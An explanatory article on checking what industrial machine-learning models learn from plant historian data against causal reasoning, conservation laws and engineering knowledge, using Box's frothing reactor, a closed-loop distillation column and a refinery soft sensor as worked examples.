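# Checking what industrial AI has learned against physics and engineering knowledge before it acts

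## Why a model that predicts a plant well can mislead whoever acts on it

Industrial AI software learns from the operating records of a refinery, a chemical works, a paper mill or a building's ventilation plant. From years of sensor readings, it learns patterns such as which temperatures accompany a good batch, how much steam a given feed rate needs, and how a pump vibrates in the weeks before it breaks down. Companies use these models to forecast, to advise operators and sometimes to choose the plant's settings. Choosing settings requires more of a model than forecasting does, because two variables can move together in the records for years even if changing one does nothing to the other. Engineers therefore check what a model has learned against what they know about the plant from other sources: its causes and effects, the conservation of mass and energy, the direction in which it responds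 to a change, its operating limits and the ways its parts fail.

### The plant, its records and the agent

A plant runs on control loops, which the US standards agency NIST describes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures a physical property, such as the temperature in a reactor, and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a setpoint, the temperature it has to hold, and works out a correction. An actuator, typically a valve or a motor, makes the correction, here by letting in more or less coolant. Engineers call the temperature the controlled variable and the coolant flow the manipulated variable. The process gain is the change, positive or negative, in the controlled variable once it settles, per unit change in the manipulated variable. If one extra litre of coolant a minute cools the reactor by half a degree,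 the gain is −0.5.

A loop that corrects itself like this is a closed loop. Plants also have open loops, which run on fixed settings regardless of the output, and equipment that people control by hand. Control loops are often layered, with a supervisory controller sending setpoints to local controllers, which make the moment-to-moment adjustments. Operators watch screens and change setpoints when they see a reason to. Interlocks are separate from these controls and use fixed protective logic to block an action or shut equipment down when a variable crosses a limit.

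The historian is the database that stores a plant's sensor readings, setpoints and valve positions over time. Each named signal is called a tag. Ziletti (2026) notes in *A Synthetic Benchmark for Target-Centric Causal Discovery in Industrial Processes* that a historian normally holds averages over fixed intervals. It also holds only what somebody decided to measure, so it often omits the purity of a raw material and usually omits the reason an operator adjusted a valve.

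Most data in a historian is closed-loop, meaning that controllers and operators were reacting to the process while it was being logged. For example, when a cold feed enters a reactor, the controller moves the coolant valve to keep the temperature steady. Ziletti models such a loop and finds that the tighter the control, the less the disturbance shows up in the temperature record and the more it shows up in the valve record. The temperature still affects the product, but it hardly varies, so its effect is hard to find in the data.

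Learned models can sit at several levels of this structure, as *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* describes. The American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, wrote this guidance with seven partner agencies and published it on 3 December 2025 (NSA, 2025). Small predictive models run on some local controllers and detect anomalies. Larger ones analyse historian data for the whole site, predict when equipment will need maintenance and give operators recommendations. The guidance places language models mostly in the business networks above the plant, where they work on exported data, and advises that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

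An agent is software that chooses actions on the plant and carries them out or requests them. It may be an optimiser, a controller that learned by trial and error, or a language model with access to tools. With the least authority, the agent recommends a setpoint and an operator decides. With more, it files a change that takes effect once a person approves it. With the most, it writes setpoints itself, and the local loops carry them out within seconds or minutes without a person checking each one. The interlocks stay active in every case, but they trip only when a value passes a limit, so a bad setpoint inside the normal range does not trigger them.

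### Box's frothing reactor

*Use and Abuse of Regression* (1966), by the statistician George Box, describes the central difficulty by separating two aims of fitting an equation to process data. One is to predict a result from passive observation, assuming that the system that produced the data carries on undisturbed. The other is to find out how deliberate changes will affect the result, in order to improve the process. Box used a chemical reactor to show that an equation that serves the first aim may be useless for the second.

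A reactor froths from time to time, and operators raise the pressure whenever it does, which suppresses the froth. The froth comes from an unmeasured impurity in the feed that also lowers the yield. Pressure has no effect on yield. Over the months, the records fill with batches at high pressure and low yield, and an analyst who fits yield against pressure gets a coefficient that is, in Box's words, "highly significant".

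The table illustrates the mechanism with numbers that are not Box's own. Suppose impurity takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 on some scale, equally often. Each unit of impurity lowers yield by 2 points, and the operators raise the pressure by 1 bar for each unit. The last two columns show the result of setting the pressure to 5 bar regardless of froth.

| Impurity (unmeasured) | Pressure the operators set (bar) | Recorded yield (%) | Yield the fitted line predicts at 5 bar (%) | Yield the reactor gives at 5 bar (%) |
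|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 1 | 6 | 88 | 90 | 88, with froth |
| 2 | 7 | 86 | 90 | 86, with froth |
| 3 | 8 | 84 | 90 | 84, with froth |

The line yield = 100 − 2 × pressure passes through every recorded pair of pressure and yield. Because its slope is −2 points per bar, lowering the pressure appears to raise yield, and an agent with the goal of raising yield would lower it. The agent would expect 90% from every batch, but the reactor would still average 87%, and three batches in four would froth.

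The line works as a forecast. A shift manager who sees the pressure at 8 bar can rightly expect a yield of 84%, because the operators' habit makes pressure an indicator of impurity. The association is real, and its statistical significance correctly measures how unlikely so strong an association would be by chance. But it is a mistake to treat the slope as a process gain, which in this reactor is zero.

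The impurity here is a confounder, a variable that influences two others and so makes them move together. For straight-line relationships the size of the damage follows from a short formula:

fitted slope = true effect of pressure + (effect of impurity on yield) × (rise in impurity per bar of pressure in the records)

In the reactor this is 0 + (−2) × 1 = −2. If pressure had an effect of its own, the second term would distort it, and a large enough distortion would reverse the sign. Feedback in a plant can cause such a reversal, as it does in the records of a distillation column that control engineers discussed in 1991.

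In causal inference, the average yield among batches that happened to run at 5 bar is written E[yield | pressure = 5], which is 90 because only pure feed ran at 5 bar. The average yield if someone sets every batch to 5 bar is written E[yield | do(pressure = 5)], which is 87. The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who arranged causal questions in a hierarchy of rungs. *Industrial-Grade Smart Troubleshooting through Causal Technical Language Processing* (2024) places ordinary machine learning on the lowest rung, where a model describes what goes with what and confounders can create spurious links. Questions about interventions belong to the rung above. Thirty years after the froth example, Box warned again in *Quality Quandaries* (1996) that a regression on "happenstance data", meaning records collected without a designed experiment, may forecast usefully and still be "totally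 misleading" about causes.

### Why held-out error does not reveal the mistake

Machine-learning practitioners usually judge a model by its held-out error. They train the model on part of the data and measure how far its predictions are from the true values in the rest. This catches a model that has merely memorised its training data.

Testing the model on held-out batches does not catch the froth error. Three more batches from the same reactor might have impurity of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The operators would set the pressure to 5.5, 6.5 and 7.5 bar, and the yields would be 89, 87 and 85%. The fitted line predicts exactly these yields, so the held-out error is zero.

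A second imaginary reactor shows why a better test of the same kind would not help. In this one, pressure really does lower the yield by 2 points per bar, and the impurity causes only froth. The operators have the same habit as those at Box's reactor, and the two reactors' records are identical. Yet a cut from 8 to 5 bar gains 6 points of yield in the second reactor and none in Box's. A model's held-out error is the same for both, and a larger model, a longer history or a different split of the data would not distinguish them, because all of these still rely on the records. Even an impurity sensor would not help while the operators kept strictly to their habit, because impurity and pressure would always rise together and no calculation could determine how much of the lost yield each caused.

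Real operators are less regular than that, since some react late and others overshoot. If this irregularity is unrelated to the impurity, it weakens the false slope but does not remove it. When half of the variance in pressure comes from the irregularity, the slope in Box's reactor shrinks from −2 to −1. An impurity sensor would now help, because the irregular batches would make it possible for a regression on both variables to show that pressure has no effect.

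Held-out error does rise when the test data come from a period when the plant was run differently. If a new crew had run the reactor at 5 bar throughout, the model would have predicted 90% for every batch in the table and missed by 0, 2, 4 and 6 points. Held-out error therefore misses the problem when the test and training data come from the same operating regime, as they do in a random split of historian data. An agent that acts on the model ends that regime. Accurate models also led to bad decisions in a more realistic setting, a vinyl acetate plant.

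Ziletti generated 1,190 artificial batch plants, whose causes are known exactly, to measure how often plain association would mislead an engineer looking for something to adjust. Each plant has a target, such as product quality, and 20 or 40 recorded variables. A few of these variables act on the target directly. Others, which Ziletti calls siblings, have no effect on the target but move with a true cause because an unmeasured condition, such as raw-material purity, drives both. Others are downstream measurements, which respond to the target. To confirm the labels, Ziletti replayed one plant per configuration with all random noise held fixed and shifted one variable at a time, which cannot be done in a real plant. Shifting a sibling or a downstream measurement did not change the target at all.

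In the standard configuration, simple correlation flagged an average of 18.2 of 19 candidate variables as related to the target, which is hardly better than a random list. Across all the plants, it ranked a downstream measurement first 33% of the time, and when the true causes explained only a small part of the target, it did so on all ten plants. A downstream measurement can also predict the target well without causing it. For example, the moisture of a product after drying may be an excellent guide to how the reaction went, but drying the product further will not improve the reaction.

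Methods that adjust for the other recorded variables did much better in the standard configuration. Under strong confounding, two of them, PCMCI+ and DoubleML, still ranked a true cause first on all ten plants. When Ziletti combined several difficulties, including a faint signal, strong confounding and causes that act only jointly, PCMCI+ returned an empty list on 31% of the plants and DoubleML on 67%. Somebody about to move a valve is better off with an empty list than with a confident wrong answer.

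These results overstate how well the methods would work on Box's reactor, because the hidden confounder in Ziletti's plants affects the target only through a cause that the historian records. A method can adjust for that cause and remove the false link. Box's impurity affects the yield directly and is not recorded, so a method cannot adjust for it. Operator reactions did little harm in the benchmark, but Ziletti's simulated operators change a true cause after the target has deviated, whereas Box's change a variable that has no effect on the yield. Ziletti's synthetic plants also reproduce the causal structure of batch production but not its physics.

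*Causal inference for data centric engineering* (2022), a review of causal inference methods for engineers, confirms that unmeasured confounders are the hard case. It explains that some of these methods give valid answers only if the data include every confounder, and that no reliable diagnostic can fully test whether they do. An engineer who applies one of them to a historian is assuming that the historian records every confounder.

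Box's answer was to experiment. In a collection of his sayings published by the University of St Andrews, he remarks that passive watching cannot show how a system responds to interference, and that to find out "you have to interfere with it". In the frothing reactor, an engineer could toss a coin before each batch to choose between 5 and 8 bar, and ignore the froth. Both groups would average about 87%, and the supposed gain would disappear. The test would produce a good deal of froth, and on other equipment a similar test could ruin a batch or create a hazard. Practice falls short of principle outside engineering too. In *Experimental reasoning in social science* (2023), a statistician endorses randomised experiments as the gold standard but admits that almost none of his own applied papers used them. Plants do run deliberate tests, but nobody can test every link that a model infers from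 thousands of tags.

### Four ways to be wrong, and what to check against

Lack of causation is one of four faults that a learned relationship can have, and the faults call for different checks.

A model can learn a physically impossible relationship and still predict well. Suppose that 100 tonnes an hour enter a separator running at a steady level, and a model predicts 62 tonnes of product and 41 of by-product. Each figure may be within a few per cent of the truth, so the error on held-out data looks acceptable, but the total is 3 tonnes an hour more than entered. An optimiser set to maximise revenue from the product will drift towards the settings where this excess is largest.

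A relationship may also be sound only within the range of the data. The froth records cover 5 to 8 bar, but the fitted line also gives a yield of 76% at 12 bar, where no batch was recorded. A plant can leave the range unintentionally when its feed or equipment changes. CISA and ASD's ACSC call the resulting loss of accuracy model drift and list it among the main risks of AI in plants.

The fault can also lie in the measurement. If a pressure gauge reads 1 bar too high, a model trained on its readings learns the gauge's error along with the reactor's behavior. Testing on a random split again won't reveal the error, because the same gauge supplied both the training data and the test data. Bad readings also make it harder to identify causes. When Ziletti added slowly drifting error to every sensor, the share of true causes in the lists from PCMCI+ fell from 0.79 to 0.47. The method can adjust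 only for a variable's measured value, so some of the false association remains when that differs from the true value.

The froth line has none of these three faults. A yield of 90% is possible, 5 bar lies within the data, and the gauge works. It would pass a mass balance, a range check and a sensor check, and it would still be wrong to act on. Engineers therefore draw on several kinds of knowledge:

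- Knowledge of cause and effect, from plant drawings and an understanding of the process, tells an engineer which variables can influence which others.
- Conservation laws require that the mass and energy entering a piece of equipment either leave it or accumulate inside it.
- The direction of a response, up or down, is often certain even where its size is not, so a process gain with the wrong sign exposes a bad model.
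- Operating limits mark the pressures, temperatures and flows beyond which the equipment is unsafe or the model has no data.
- Known failure modes, the specific ways in which components and sensors fail, with their usual causes and signs, help an engineer to recognise a pattern that comes from a faulty part.

All of this knowledge comes from outside the records, so it can reveal errors that held-out data cannot, but it also has gaps. A drawing of Box's reactor would not rule out the false link between pressure and yield, because it would show that the pressure acts on the vessel where the reaction takes place. Only someone who suspected the feed, or who knew the chemistry well enough to say that pressure does not affect the yield, could have ruled it out.

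## A distillation column whose records show the wrong sign

The false slope in Box's frothing reactor looks plausible because pressure affects the yield of many reactions. Engineers had a better chance of catching the error in a distillation column that MacGregor, Marlin and Kresta discussed at a process control conference in 1991, because basic distillation theory determines the direction of the effect.

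A distillation column is a tall vessel that separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. Vapour rises through a stack of trays while liquid runs down over them. On each tray, the substances that boil easily tend to move into the vapour and the heavier ones into the liquid, so the vapour gets purer as it rises. A condenser at the top turns the vapour back into liquid. Part of this liquid leaves as the overhead product, and the rest, called the reflux, returns to the column and washes heavier substances out of the rising vapour. More reflux gives a purer overhead product but uses more heat and yields less product from the same amount of vapour. Reflux is the manipulated variable, purity is the controlled variable, and the process gain is positive.

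An engineer fitted a regression to the column's records and got a negative slope, as if more reflux made the product less pure. In *Data Quality Over Quantity*, Lim, Elnawawi and colleagues (2022) retell the case as a warning to people who build models from plant data. The controller and the operators raised the reflux whenever purity fell and lowered it when purity rose. The extra reflux restored only part of the lost purity, so purity was still poor during periods of high reflux. In their conference slides, Lim, Elnawawi and colleagues (2023) mention only operators who adjusted the reflux by hand, and this difference affects which checks would have caught the problem.

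### What the regression learned

Two equations are enough to reproduce the effect. Let y be the purity and u the reflux, both measured as deviations from their normal values, and let d be the change in purity that disturbances would cause if nobody reacted:

y = Ku + d (the column)

u = −Cy (the feedback)

K is the column's process gain and C is how strongly the controller reacts to a purity error; both are positive. The second equation can be written y = −u/C, so every recorded pair of reflux and purity lies on a line with slope −1/C. A regression of purity on reflux finds this line, whose slope does not depend on K, so the model has learned how the controller behaves and nothing about the column.

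With K = 0.5 and C = 2, if a disturbance would lower purity by 1 unit, the feedback adds 1 unit of reflux, which recovers half of the loss, and the historian records u = 1 and y = −0.5. A disturbance twice as large gives u = 2 and y = −1. The slope is −0.5, and it would still be −0.5 if K were 1, or if K were zero because the reflux had no effect.

An agent that replaced the controller and relied on this slope would push purity further from its target at every step. With purity 1 unit below target, it would cut reflux by 2 units, predicting a gain of 1, but purity would fall by another unit. The shortfall would then be 2, so the agent would cut reflux by 4 more. The shortfall would keep doubling until the reflux reached its lower limit or an interlock tripped.

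A neural network trained on the same two tags has only that line to learn from. *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (Lippi, 2026) describes this bias in networks trained on data from a system under feedback. These networks learn to reproduce the effects of unmeasured disturbances along with the system's own response.

### A deliberate test signal

Suppose an engineer now adds small random changes e to the reflux, chosen without regard to the disturbances. The feedback equation becomes u = −Cy + e, and solving it together with the column equation gives

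y = (Ke + d) / (1 + KC)

u = (e − Cd) / (1 + KC)

The slope of an ordinary regression is the covariance of y and u divided by the variance of u, which works out as

slope = (K·var(e) − C·var(d)) / (var(e) + C²·var(d))

The test signal moves the slope towards K, and the disturbances move it towards −1/C. With K = 0.5, C = 2 and var(d) = 1, the slope is −0.5 without a test signal, 0 when var(e) is 4 and 0.3 when var(e) is 16. To bring it within 10% of K, the engineer would need a var(e) of 76, which means reflux changes nearly nine times as large as the disturbances. A longer record does not reduce this error. Lim and colleagues write that models fitted to closed-loop data will show a change of sign, but by the formula the sign reverses only when K·var(e) is smaller than C·var(d).

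The engineer can do much better by using the record of e itself. Because e is unrelated to d, its covariance with purity is K·var(e)/(1 + KC) and its covariance with reflux is var(e)/(1 + KC). Dividing the first by the second leaves

cov(y,e) / cov(u,e) = K

This holds for any size of test signal above zero, and the engineer doesn't need to know C or the size of the disturbances. Statisticians call e an instrumental variable. The method depends on two conditions. First, e must be unrelated to the disturbances, so an operator who delays every downward move until the column is quiet spoils the test. Second, e must affect purity only through the reflux, so nobody should change the heating in step with e.

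The ratio equals K exactly only in an infinitely long record. In a finite record, chance correlations between e and d cause an error, typically of size (1 + KC)·sd(d) / (sd(e)·√n), where sd is the standard deviation and n is the number of independent samples. Halving the test signal therefore quadruples the number of samples needed for the same precision.

### Checks before fitting anything

Some checks require only desk work. Data historians usually store a mode tag for each control loop, which reads automatic when the controller moves the valve and manual when it does not. Lim and colleagues recommend checking this tag before using the data, along with the tag that records whether advanced process control (supervisory software that coordinates many loops) was on. They add that individual variables may be out of service even while advanced control is active.

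The slides give an example in which the mode tag alone would mislead. The reading of a temperature controller, tagged 52TC111, fluctuates more after 5 pm, and the setpoint begins to follow the temperature instead of leading it. The mode tag shows that the loop has switched to manual, in which the setpoint copies the current reading so that returning to automatic does not jolt the process. The loop switched because the advanced control came on and began to command the flow controller beneath 52TC111 directly. An analyst who kept only the "manual" hours, believing them free of feedback, would have selected the hours when the advanced control was running.

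Operators who adjust reflux by hand cause a similar problem. They respond to purity just as a controller would, but the mode tag shows manual and no other tag records the feedback loop. If the slides give the right version of the 1991 case, a check of the mode tag would have passed the data as usable. Finding the cause required someone who knew, or asked, how the operators ran the column.

Timing also needs checking, because purity takes time to respond to reflux. If reflux switches between high and low every two hours and purity follows two hours late, a table that pairs simultaneous readings matches every high reflux with a low purity, and the slope comes out negative even without feedback. Lim and colleagues advise shifting the signals by the time the process takes to settle. Engineers can estimate that time from how long material stays in the equipment, or take it from the models in an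 existing advanced controller. The right shift changes with the feed rate, so a single value may not suit the whole record.

Laboratory measurements add a second delay. A technician may take a sample at 8 am and report its purity in the afternoon, so the analyst has to match the result with the 8 am readings. At many plants, operators flip a switch to record when they take a sample, but they sometimes flip it early or late. When exporting data, some systems by default repeat the latest laboratory value at every time step until the next one arrives, which fills the data with purities that nobody measured.

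Once the signals are aligned, their order in time can reveal feedback. If purity usually drops first and reflux rises afterwards, the records mainly show reflux responding to purity.

The last desk check compares each fitted sign with engineering knowledge. It rejects the slope of −0.5 but accepts the slope of 0.3, which is 40% too small. An agent using that slope to raise purity by 1 unit would add 3.3 units of reflux and raise purity by 1.7. Forcing the slope to be positive, as designers of some polymer plant controllers do, doesn't help either, because the best-fitting non-negative slope for the original records is zero. The sign check can reject a model, but the engineer still has to find K.

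### Step tests and evolutionary operation

A step test measures K directly. An engineer puts the loop in manual, moves the reflux by a fixed amount, waits for purity to settle and divides the change in purity by the change in reflux. Several steps up and down help average out the disturbances.

The work of testing grows quickly with the size of the plant. Patwardhan and Gopaluni report in *A Receding Horizon Approach to Input Design for Closed Loop Identification* that industrial controllers of the type they study have between 5 × 10 and 50 × 100 inputs and outputs. They add that a traditional test on a refinery's crude unit can take several weeks and keep an engineer in the control room for many shifts. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Distillation Model-Predictive Control Projects* calls step tests "vexatious and expensive" and warns that they may breach process, equipment,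 safety and environmental limits. The paper promotes simulation as a replacement for such tests, which is a reason to stress their drawbacks, but pushing a column off its setpoint does make its product worse for a while.

The two-equation column illustrates the trade-off. Suppose it takes an hour to settle, so that each hour gives one independent sample, and that product fails its specification when purity is more than 1 unit below average. Suppose also that the disturbances and the test signal are normally distributed. The table shows what it takes to estimate K with a standard error of 0.05, a tenth of K's value, while the controller stays on.

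| Variance of the test signal | Hours of testing | Standard deviation of purity | Time off specification (%) | Extra hours off specification over the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (normal running) | K cannot be found | 0.50 | 2.3 | none |
| 0.04 | 40,000 | 0.50 | 2.3 | 22 |
| 4 | 400 | 0.71 | 7.9 | 22 |
| 16 | 100 | 1.12 | 18.6 | 16 |

The total amount of spoiled product hardly depends on the size of the test signal. A gentle test spreads the loss over four and a half years, so nobody would notice it, while a strong one concentrates it in four days. The choice between them therefore depends on other factors. A strong test brings the equipment closer to its limits, and a customer may tolerate a slightly variable product but not four bad days. The drawback of a gentle test is that the column changes over four years.

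Testing with the controller on also keeps purity steadier than testing in manual. Finding K in 100 hours takes a test signal with a variance of 16 with the controller on and only 4 in manual. But the standard deviation of purity is 1.12 with the controller on and 1.41 in manual, because nothing counteracts the disturbances in manual.

Patwardhan and Gopaluni found a stronger reason to keep the controller on when they simulated a high-purity distillation column with two inputs and two outputs. The inputs almost cancel each other. Raising one by a unit changes each output by about 1, but raising both together changes each by only 0.014. A conventional test in manual mode, which moved the inputs independently, mostly showed the large effects. All four gains in the resulting model had the right sign and were only about 14 to 20% too small, so they would have passed a sign check. But raising the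 first output by a unit without changing the second requires raising both inputs by about 40 units, and the model's answer was to cut both by about 37. A model from a test with the controller on gave the correct answer of about 40.

Their test uses model predictive control, in which a controller computes a series of future moves from a model, carries out the first and then recalculates. Normally it picks the moves that keep the outputs closest to target. For the test, Patwardhan and Gopaluni had it pick the moves that disturbed the outputs most while trying to keep them within their limits. *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (2025) also designs tests under limits on how far they may disturb the output.

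Box had proposed the gentlest kind of plant experiment decades earlier, while working at Imperial Chemical Industries in Manchester. Box (1957), in *Evolutionary Operation*, argued that a plant should produce information about how to improve its product as well as the product itself. The plant's own staff run the scheme during normal production. They choose two or three settings and try every combination of slightly high and slightly low values, with the usual settings as a centre point. The effects are smaller than the ordinary fluctuations in the product, so the staff learn very little from one cycle. They repeat the cycle and average the results until an effect stands out, then move the centre in the better direction and start again.

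In *Process Improvement Through Evolutionary Operation*, Sorensen (1960) of U.S. Steel's research laboratory described the method as a way to run trials on production equipment without interfering with routine work. In *Application of EVOP and Other Optimization Techniques to Processing Plants*, Bacon (1967) of Du Pont of Canada wrote that various industries had adopted it successfully because it was simple and cheap and kept output and quality steady. The first row of tests in the table suggests that the answer arrives too late to be useful when disturbances are five times as large as the planned changes and each sample takes an hour. The method suits processes that settle quickly or vary little, and links already identified as worth improving. On the distillation column, the staff would also have to keep the purity controller from undoing each change, or log the changes and apply the ratio.

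### Recovering the column from existing records

Records sometimes contain an unplanned test signal. When operators change the purity setpoint by r, the feedback becomes u = −C(y − r), so Cr takes the place of e and cov(y,r)/cov(u,r) gives K. This method works only if the operators changed the setpoint for a reason unrelated to the disturbances, such as a new customer's specification, and not because the feed had deteriorated.

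Most records contain few such changes. *Maximizing information from chemical engineering data sets* (2022) notes that the vast majority of data from large plants comes from normal operation at one or a few routine points, and that better control has reduced the variation further. The open challenges it lists include learning a plant's own response from closed-loop data and balancing cautious operation against exploration.

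Where the setpoint does vary, the result depends heavily on the method. In an exercise from Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023), students analyze 10,000 measurements from a closed loop whose true response the instructors know. A standard frequency analysis shows a resonance peak that does not exist, with narrow confidence limits around it. A model that does not describe the disturbances differs greatly from the true system, even though the students give it the right structure. A model that also describes how the disturbances evolve comes very close. So does a two-stage fit, which first predicts the input from the setpoint alone and then relates the output to that prediction. In the simple column, the two-stage fit amounts to the covariance ratio.

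Describing the disturbances helps because real loops have delays. A cold spell that lowers purity now will probably still lower it in ten minutes, by which time the controller has reacted. Unless the model accounts for this persistence, it may attribute the weather's effect to the reflux. *Estimating Closed-Loop Multiple-Input Single-Output Dynamic Systems using Gaussian Processes* (2026) identifies the same error in a more flexible kind of model, and the remedies it considers again use measured outside signals, typically setpoints or deliberate test moves. Unlike the Linköping students, an engineer who applies such a remedy to a real plant also doesn't know what form the true system takes.

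Another approach, the indirect method, uses knowledge of the controller. In the simple column, the test signal changes purity by K/(1 + KC), or 0.25, per unit. An engineer who knows that C is 2 can solve for K and get 0.5. If the controller supplies only half of the reaction and operators supply the rest by hand, an engineer who counts only the controller will use C = 1 and get 0.33 instead of 0.5. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) notes that closed-loop data may make it impossible to separate a process's parameters from the controller's, even when open-loop data would determine them uniquely.

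Recent work extends the indirect method to neural networks and nonlinear plants. *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (2025) trains a network on the response to a test signal, then uses the known controller to recover the plant. This requires a test signal much stronger than the measurement noise. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) explains that noise still biases the fit in such plants when its effect on the output depends on the test signal, which can happen. These methods can represent a far more complicated column than y = Ku + d, but they need the same outside signal.

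A change of controller can sometimes take its place. With K = 0.5, retuning the feedback from C = 2 to C = 4 reduces the standard deviation of purity from 1/2 to 1/3 of the disturbances' standard deviation, and only K = 0.5 is consistent with both figures. This assumes that the disturbances were equally strong before and after the change, which is hard to confirm if nobody measured them. *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control* (2025) describes a sugar mill, a process without an adequate first-principles model, where engineers alternately revised the model and the controller. The controller in use affected what they could learn from each batch of data, and they discarded much of the data after inspecting it. They needed a model good enough to improve the next controller, which is a more modest aim than finding the mill's true response.

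Closed-loop data can even be better for some purposes. Kresta, Marlin and MacGregor (1994), in *Development of inferential process models using PLS*, studied soft sensors, models that estimate a quantity such as purity from others that are easier to measure, such as temperatures. They found that if a controller will act on the estimate, engineers usually cannot train the soft sensor on open-loop data and should collect data under feedback as close as possible to the final control scheme. This is because the soft sensor has to estimate purity correctly while that controller is running, and how temperatures and purity move together depends on the controller.

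An agent that takes over the reflux becomes the controller, so its actions shape the data it learns from next. Lippi points out that the steadier it holds the process, the less there is to learn. Lippi proposes keeping a conventional controller in place to stabilize the system while the network keeps learning slowly, with a cap on the size of each update. In simulation, this kept the system closer to its intended path than a network frozen after training did, and removing the cap made the network overreact to passing fluctuations. Lippi tested the approach on an oscillator representing the joint of a wearable robot, which responds far faster than a distillation column and has only one quantity to control.

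## Choosing a refinery model's inputs with causal graphs and plant drawings

A step test measures one process gain at a time, so an engineer choosing a model's inputs from dozens of tags needs a quicker way to narrow them down. Causal discovery algorithms infer from existing records which variables influence others. They produce a causal graph, in which an arrow runs from each cause to its direct effects. The Burnaby Refinery in British Columbia and the University of British Columbia used causal discovery to build a soft sensor for the biological content of fuel.

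The refinery adds canola oil, tallow and other biological oils to the petroleum entering its fluid catalytic cracker, where a hot powdered catalyst breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as gasoline. Carbon builds up on the catalyst as coke, and a regenerator burns it off, which reheats the catalyst. Fuel rules in British Columbia and California give refiners credits for biological carbon, but a refiner has to show how much of it ends up in each product. The accepted method measures carbon-14, an isotope that recently living matter contains and fossil oil does not. Laboratories charge about $500 a sample, and each result applies only to the moment the sample was taken.

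### The soft sensor

Su, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Tracking the green coke production when co-processing lipids*, built their sensor, a linear regression, from 17 months of hourly data. It predicts the total carbon dioxide in the regenerator's flue gas from the two feed flows and a few other variables. Dividing the coefficient for biological feed by the one for fossil feed should give how much coke a barrel of biological feed produces relative to a barrel of fossil feed. With that ratio and the current blend, the refinery can work out how much of the carbon dioxide comes from the biological feed.

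In their conference slides, Lim and colleagues use the case to warn against feeding every tag into a model, and call the model with all features "mediocre". But even that model used a short list of inputs, which the team had chosen using its knowledge of the process and the cracker's heat balance. Causal discovery reduced the list to five: fossil feed, biological feed, preheat temperature, catalyst circulation rate and the steam from the catalyst cooler. On the 30% of the data held out for testing, the five-input model had an R² of 0.95, meaning it accounted for 95% of the variation in carbon dioxide. Its root-mean-square error of 494, in the units of the carbon dioxide reading, was the lowest of all the methods Su and colleagues compared.

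Picking the five inputs most correlated with carbon dioxide worked less well. Biological feed and preheat temperature correlated only weakly with carbon dioxide, although both directly affect how much coke forms. A real cause can have a low correlation if, for instance, biological feed usually replaces fossil feed, because the reduction in fossil feed partly offsets the effect of the added biological feed on total carbon dioxide.

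### Removing links by holding a third variable fixed

Many causal discovery algorithms start with a link between every pair of variables and delete the ones that the data do not support. Suppose that the temperature of a plant's cooling water and the temperature of a storage tank have a correlation of 0.64. Each also has a correlation of 0.8 with the ambient temperature. The algorithm needs to know whether the two signals remain related once ambient temperature is held fixed. It fits each signal to ambient temperature with a straight line, subtracts the fitted values and correlates what is left. The result is the partial correlation, which also follows directly from the three correlations:

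partial correlation = (0.64 − 0.8 × 0.8) / √((1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.8²)) = 0 / 0.36 = 0

The weather explains the whole association, so the algorithm deletes the link between the water and the tank. If their correlation had been 0.75, the partial correlation would have been 0.31 and the algorithm would have kept the link. The algorithm repeats the test for other pairs, holding one variable fixed, then two, and so on.

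In real data the partial correlation is never exactly zero, so the algorithm keeps a link if the value is larger than chance would likely produce. With about 9,000 independent samples, that threshold is only 0.02. But consecutive hourly readings are far from independent, and a test that assumes independence will keep many links that arose by chance. Sensor error also makes the algorithm keep false links. If a fifth of the variance in the ambient reading is error, the partial correlation in the example rises from 0 to 0.26.

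Deleting links does not determine the direction of those that remain. The example's three correlations would also arise in a chain, where a steam flow changes a reactor's temperature and the temperature changes its pressure. But if two unrelated variables become related when a third is held fixed, the links from both must point towards the third, provided that the method's assumptions hold. For example, suppose two feed flows are unrelated to each other but each has a correlation of 0.6 with coke. Holding coke fixed gives the feeds a partial correlation of −0.56, because for a given amount of coke, more of one feed implies less of the other.

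Su and colleagues used a different algorithm, DirectLiNGAM, which infers the direction of cause and effect from the shape of the random variation. Suppose a feed flow x is 1 above or 1 below normal with equal probability, and coke y equals x plus an independent disturbance that is also +1 or −1. Predicting y from x with a linear fit leaves an error equal to the disturbance, which is unrelated to x. Predicting x from y leaves an error that is 0 when y is 2 or −2, and 1 or −1 when y is 0. This error depends on y, so y is not the cause. The algorithm picks the variable that comes closest to passing this test against all the others, puts it first in the causal order, subtracts its effects and repeats. If the variation follows the normal distribution, both directions pass and the method cannot tell cause from effect.

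### Adding plant drawings, flow direction and time order

A piping and instrumentation diagram shows a plant's vessels, pipes, valves, sensors and control loops. Lim and colleagues recommend reviewing these drawings before any modelling, because they show how tags are connected. If no pipe, heat exchanger or control signal connects two pieces of equipment, an engineer can forbid a direct link between their tags. Flow direction can rule out an arrow from a downstream composition to an upstream one, unless a recycle stream or a controller carries the influence back. Flow direction is a less reliable guide for pressure, because a blockage downstream raises the pressure upstream.

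Cao, Su and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Discovery based on Observational Data and Process Knowledge in Industrial Processes*, put such knowledge into a matrix with one entry for each possible arrow: 0 forbids the arrow, 1 requires it, and −1 leaves it to the data. They tested this on seven variables from the same cracker, using 8,955 hourly samples from one year. Their reference graph has six arrows. Fossil feed, biological feed, catalyst circulation and feed temperature affect burned coke, which affects regenerator temperature and steam production. Besides DirectLiNGAM, they ran GFCI, which combines tests like partial correlation with a search for the best-scoring graph.

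| Knowledge supplied | Algorithm | True links found (of 6) | False links | Share of reported links that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DirectLiNGAM | 3 | 11 | 0.21 |
| None | GFCI | 3 | 6 | 0.33 |
| Nothing affects the two feeds | DirectLiNGAM | 3 | 9 | 0.25 |
| Nothing affects the two feeds | GFCI | 3 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Also, steam and regenerator temperature affect nothing | DirectLiNGAM | 5 | 4 | 0.56 |
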